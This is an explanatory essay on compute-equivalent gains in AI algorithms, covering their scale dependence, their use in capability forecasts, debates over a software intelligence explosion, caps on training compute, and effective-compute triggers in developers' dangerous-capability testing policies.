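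Shen and colleagues fitted a straight line to the score against the logarithm of reinforcement learning compute, because most of their runs were too short to show where performance would level off. The line was steeper for models pretrained on more text, so the same improvement in score converts into a smaller compute-equivalent gain for those models. For example, if a new method adds 3 percentage points and tenfold compute adds 10, the gain is 10^(3/10), or about 2.0. If tenfold compute adds 15 points for a better-pretrained model, the gain from the same 3-point improvement is 10^(3/15), or about 1.6. A language model with 1 billion parameters, trained on mathematics, also showed steeper lines after longer pretraining.

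The compute-equivalent gain can also depend on how many attempts the model is allowed. Reinforcement learning substantially raised the share of puzzles that the chess models solved on the first try. But for the three largest of the four model sizes tested, the share solved at least once in 16 tries hardly changed and sometimes fell slightly. The same training could therefore have a large compute-equivalent gain when the model gets one attempt and a gain of about 1 when it gets 16.

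## Using compute-equivalent gains in forecasts and policy

Forecasters mostly use compute-equivalent gains as a yearly rate, which they multiply by the growth in training compute. If compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, as before, effective compute grows twelvefold. If the largest run today takes 10²⁶ FLOP, the largest in three years would take 6.4 × 10²⁷. Methods would by then be 27 times as efficient, so matching that run with today's methods would take 1.7 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

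To get a date from this, a forecaster also has to estimate how much effective compute a capability requires. If it requires a million times today's level, twelvefold annual growth reaches that level in 5.6 years. If methods improve tenfold a year instead of threefold, the time falls to 3.7 years, and if they improve by a factor of 1.5, it rises to 7.7 years.

Underestimating the yearly gain makes the forecast date too late. Ajeya Cotra's "bioanchors" model, one of the best-known forecasts of human-level AI, originally had a median of around 2050. In Epoch AI's newsletter, Anson Ho cites the writer Scott Alexander's argument that this may have been over a decade too late because Cotra underestimated software progress. She had lowered her estimate of that progress partly because developers tune their models to benchmarks, which makes measured progress look too fast.

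In January 2025, Amodei used his estimate of about fourfold algorithmic progress a year to argue that the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 was not a breakthrough. According to DatacenterDynamics' *Anthropic CEO downplays DeepSeek models, calls for more chip sanctions*, he expected a year of progress to make a model three to four times cheaper. He also judged DeepSeek-V3 to be about a factor of 2 behind its American rivals on the scaling curve, so a model that cost an eighth as much would be on trend.

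That conclusion depends on the rate. At 2.7 a year, the same reasoning gives a factor of only 5.4, which would have put an eightfold saving ahead of the trend. At 10 a year, it gives 20, which would have put the same saving well behind. His rate seems to include better use of hardware, so it isn't strictly a compute-equivalent gain.

### Counting the same growth twice

Part of the threefold yearly gain may exist only because compute grew fourfold. On the curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted, quadrupling compute raises an unchanged Transformer's gain over the LSTM by a factor of about 1.7. If this effect accounts for half of the yearly gain on a logarithmic scale, growing compute and new methods each contribute a factor of about 1.73, and the two multiply to 3.

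Now suppose a forecaster uses tests of modern Transformers to work out how much capability improves with compute. On the Transformer's own curve, quadrupling compute counts as a factor of 4. The extra factor of 1.73 measures how much further an LSTM would have fallen behind. The Transformer's steeper curve already includes that advantage, so multiplying by 1.73 again counts it twice. Without the extra factor, effective compute in terms of modern methods grows by 4 × 1.73, or 6.9 times a year. A forecast of twelvefold annual growth is therefore too high by a factor of about 5 after three years.

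The twelvefold figure would be correct if the forecaster used the LSTM's curve for both steps, but nobody has trained LSTMs at close to that scale. Even with that curve, the figure would hold only while compute kept growing fourfold. The table gives results for other growth rates, with effective compute always measured against the old algorithm.

| Yearly growth in training compute | Effective compute, with a fixed gain of 3 | Effective compute, if half the gain depends on compute |
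|---|---|---|
| None | 3× | 1.7× |
| 2× | 6× | 4.6× |
| 4× | 12× | 12× |
| 10× | 30× | 43× |

A forecaster who ignores scale dependence will expect too much progress if compute growth slows and too little if it speeds up. The first error seems more relevant, since energy, chip supply or regulation could slow compute growth. Gundlach and colleagues criticise forecasts that assume smooth gains at any level of compute, and cite *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project, as an example.

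In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026), Cunningham and colleagues explicitly assume in their calibration that better algorithms and more training compute raise capabilities only through their product, so doubling either one has the same effect. They note that this assumption fails if gains depend on scale, and they ask developers to publish efficiency estimates at several scales.

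### Could automated research speed itself up?

The yearly gain matters even more in the debate about what would happen if AI systems took over research on AI methods. Better methods would give a company more capable automated researchers, or more of them on the same chips, and these would improve the methods further. If progress kept accelerating this way without more hardware, forecasters would call it a software intelligence explosion.

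Progress might also slow because ideas become harder to find. The parameter r, the returns to research, measures how much harder they become. When cumulative research effort doubles, efficiency rises by a factor of 2^r.

To see why the threshold is 1, suppose that doubling efficiency also doubles the amount of research the AI systems do each month. Each further doubling of efficiency requires 2^(1/r) times the cumulative effort, so it takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes six months. If r is 2, the next two take 4.2 and 3 months, and in theory the infinite series of doublings ends within 21 months. If r is 0.5, the next two take 12 and 24 months, and progress keeps slowing. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes six months.

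Cunningham and colleagues show that, while progress is steady, one can estimate r from two growth rates:

$$r \approx \frac{\ln(\text{yearly gain})}{\ln(\text{yearly growth in research effort})}$$

They assume that efficiency triples each year. Research effort also roughly triples, since staff at leading companies has grown two- to threefold a year and the stock of chips about 3.3-fold. That makes r equal to 1, which is the threshold. The next table keeps the growth in effort at threefold and varies the efficiency gain.

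| Yearly gain | r | Length of each doubling, relative to the one before |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.37 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 0.70 |
| 20 | 2.7 | 0.64 |

Published estimates of the yearly gain cover this whole range, so we can't tell from them whether r is above or below 1. Errors in estimating the growth of research effort matter just as much. If effort had only doubled each year, a gain of 3 would imply an r of about 1.6.

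Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who was first author on the paper that introduced the term compute-equivalent gain, argue that a software intelligence explosion is plausible. They consider the usual estimate of a threefold gain a year conservative. A follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, gives a probability of about 60% that software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about 20% that it would compress more than ten. Each of those years includes progress from both compute and software. At the rates used above, fourfold a year for compute and threefold for software, three such years increase effective compute 1,728-fold. To match that, software would have to make nearly seven years of its usual progress in one.

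Ho now favours a yearly gain of about tenfold and says this should raise estimates of r several-fold, though by the formula above, going from threefold to tenfold roughly doubles r. He adds that progress may have sped up only recently, in which case earlier research effort produced smaller yearly gains and the correction would be smaller.

But Ho also thinks that existing estimates of r are drastically too high for another reason. They model progress as a result of research effort, sometimes combined with experiment compute, and none explicitly includes larger training runs as a cause. Training compute hardly grows in a software intelligence explosion, so gains that depend on its growth largely disappear. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) similarly argues that if algorithms would improve half as fast with training compute held constant, r would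 halve, which could very plausibly block the explosion.

Halving r lowers it from 1 to 0.5 if the compute-equivalent gain is 3 a year, but leaves it at about 1.05 if the gain is 10. Ho's two corrections, raising the gain from 3 to 10 and halving r, therefore nearly cancel, and r ends up back near the threshold of 1.

Ho came away thinking an explosion was less likely than he had before, though still possible. He gives a 15% chance to software progress as extreme as five orders of magnitude in a year. Automated researchers might find methods that work much better with the same compute, but he asks why people haven't already found them. He thinks data is a more promising way around the bottleneck, since better training environments might help without larger training runs.

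Data could also slow progress. Much of the recent improvement in data came from filtering human writing and paying experts for demonstrations. The Forethought article argues that this source runs out once AI systems surpass the best people, and that forecasts based on past gains are too aggressive if a large share of those gains came from this source. It predicts that the explosion would be slower, probably by less than a factor of two, but would not halt. The added difficulty of making better data would be about the same at every later stage, so each stage could still be shorter than the last.

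James Tillman, in an August 2026 analysis for Forethought, argues that scale dependence could raise or lower estimates of future progress. It lowers the rate of past progress at constant compute, which suggests slower progress in a future with fixed hardware. But it also makes past progress a less reliable guide. Tillman compares the possible improvements to separate pools, each of which becomes available only once training runs reach a certain size. An explosion that began when the largest runs took 10³² FLOP might produce many algorithms that offer no benefit at 10²⁷. This is a good reason for wider uncertainty, but it doesn't show that those pools contain many improvements. Tillman's evidence that scale opens up possibilities is little more than analogies, such as the human brain being largely a scaled-up primate brain.

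The threshold of 1 for r assumes that doubling efficiency doubles research effort, which isn't yet true because people still do much of the research. Cunningham and colleagues therefore estimate how much today's models help, measuring capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. They use an earlier estimate that doubling effective compute adds about 4.5 points to the index. If r is 1, each extra point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% for progress to accelerate without growth in any other input. Their rough estimate is 9%, based on how much AI engineers say the tools help them, so the feedback loop isn't yet strong enough, though they expect the figure to rise.

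This conclusion also depends on the yearly gain. By the same formula, an r of 2.1 would lower the requirement from 15% to about 7%, so the estimated 9% would already be enough. An r of 0.5 would raise it to about 31%. Research effort may also now be growing much faster than threefold. Cunningham and colleagues cite a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If efficiency isn't improving much faster in response, r is lower than they assume.

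They also describe how an acceleration could be real but short. Suppose training has two steps that each use half the compute, and AI systems can improve only one of them. Even if they cut that step's compute to zero, the total gain would be only 2. An early burst of gains from automated research would then be weak evidence of whether the acceleration would last.

### Caps on training compute

Some policy proposals would limit the compute anyone may use to train a model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Tillman discusses, recommends a maximum of 10²⁴ FLOP. It also states that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 a year. A cap on compute alone would lose its effect over time, so the proposal would also restrict research on algorithms, although it calls this "controversial and normally a bad idea".

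The table shows how long it would take before a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could match one that takes 10²⁶ FLOP with today's methods.

| Yearly gain under the cap | Years until the cap allows today's 10²⁶ FLOP performance |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 4.2 |
| 1.73 | 8.4 |
| 1.13 | 38 |

The third row again assumes that half of the gain depends on growing compute. The last row uses the rate from Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction without the gains from the switch to the Transformer and the correction to Kaplan's rule. That rate also excludes gains from better data and post-training, so 38 years is far too long as a forecast.

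Tillman concludes that a hard cap would work better than people had thought, and that there is correspondingly less need to ban research. This conclusion depends on the assumption that most future improvements depend on scale, which is supported largely by evidence about pretraining loss. Tillman considers it likely that the same holds for the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models, but acknowledges that there is no conclusive evidence. Data filtering, by contrast, helps most when compute is scarce, as it would be under a cap. If most progress comes from such improvements, the cap would lose effectiveness sooner than Tillman expects. It would also lose effectiveness faster for capabilities that larger models already have, because a developer below the cap could distil those models.

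A cap might also slow the discovery of new methods, because that takes compute too. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much by listing 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and adding up the compute for the experiments in each original paper. The Transformer experiments took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. A quarter of the innovations needed a negligible number of operations, often because they only rearranged a calculation, though testing them could take many chips.

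Barnett then asked how many of these innovations would have been possible under a cap on compute. A cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2 would have ruled out only about half, as would a cap of eight H100 chips per project. He concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls on chips are unlikely to slow it in rival countries.

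Barnett's count could be too low or too high. The papers leave out failed experiments and often the later work showing that an innovation still helped in large models, so the true requirements may be higher. But researchers with less compute would have used it more carefully, so the requirements may instead be lower. The count also treats all innovations as equal, though a few account for most of the measured gains. Barnett suggests combining his data with compute-equivalent gains to measure the gain from each unit of research compute.

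His result is compatible with scale-dependent progress. The cap at GPT-2's level would have allowed the invention of the Transformer, but its largest measured advantages appear only in training runs that a tight cap would forbid. Gundlach and colleagues add that small experiments may not reveal which methods become valuable at scale, so limits on compute could delay discoveries as well as reduce their benefits.

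Barnett also found that, among innovations that needed a meaningful number of operations, the compute used to develop them grew by a factor of 2.5 a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4). If that continues, the median innovation will take about 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028, summed over all its experiments. Caps near that level could then slow research more than his historical count suggests.

Conversely, a policy can let compute grow while trying to slow algorithmic progress. Tillman's example is *AI 2040*, which proposes expanding the largest training runs from 10²⁶ FLOP now to 10³² in 2035. If gains depend on scale, such a policy is hard to carry out, because larger runs make good ideas easier to recognise. Tillman argues that if nobody had discovered the Transformer before 2026, even a badly built one would now beat an LSTM by a factor of perhaps 100 instead of 1,000, and researchers could hardly miss it.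 Treating algorithms and compute as independent makes the policy look more effective than it would be.

### Tests triggered by effective compute

Developers have also used effective compute to decide when to test a model for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 required new tests after every fourfold increase. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 used a twofold increase, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 aimed for tests after every sixfold increase. The companies have since revised these policies.

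A trigger based on training compute alone would miss most improvements from post-training. The reasoning training behind o1 added little compute, but its gain of roughly 10 would set off any of the three triggers.

The difficulty is that the developer has to know the gain before deciding whether to test. Suppose a company doubles its training compute and adopts a new method that had a gain of 1.5 in small experiments. It calculates a threefold increase and doesn't test the model, because its trigger for testing is a fourfold increase. If the method's gain at full scale is 3, the true increase is sixfold, and the company should have tested. If the gain instead shrinks with scale, or a badly tuned baseline inflated the estimate, the company may test too early. Testing early takes some extra time and money, but testing late could let a dangerous model go unnoticed, so a cautious company would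 use the highest plausible gain.

Gains from post-training also accumulate between large training runs. According to Ho, Anthropic's policy contains an informal estimate, without supporting reasoning, that post-training improves efficiency threefold a year. At that rate, post-training alone would cross a fourfold trigger in about 15 months.

The choice of benchmark matters most here. The average gain over many tasks could stay below the trigger even if a model became much better at finding security flaws in software. To catch that, a developer would have to measure the gain on tasks closely related to that danger, which would mean starting the testing that the trigger was supposed to schedule.
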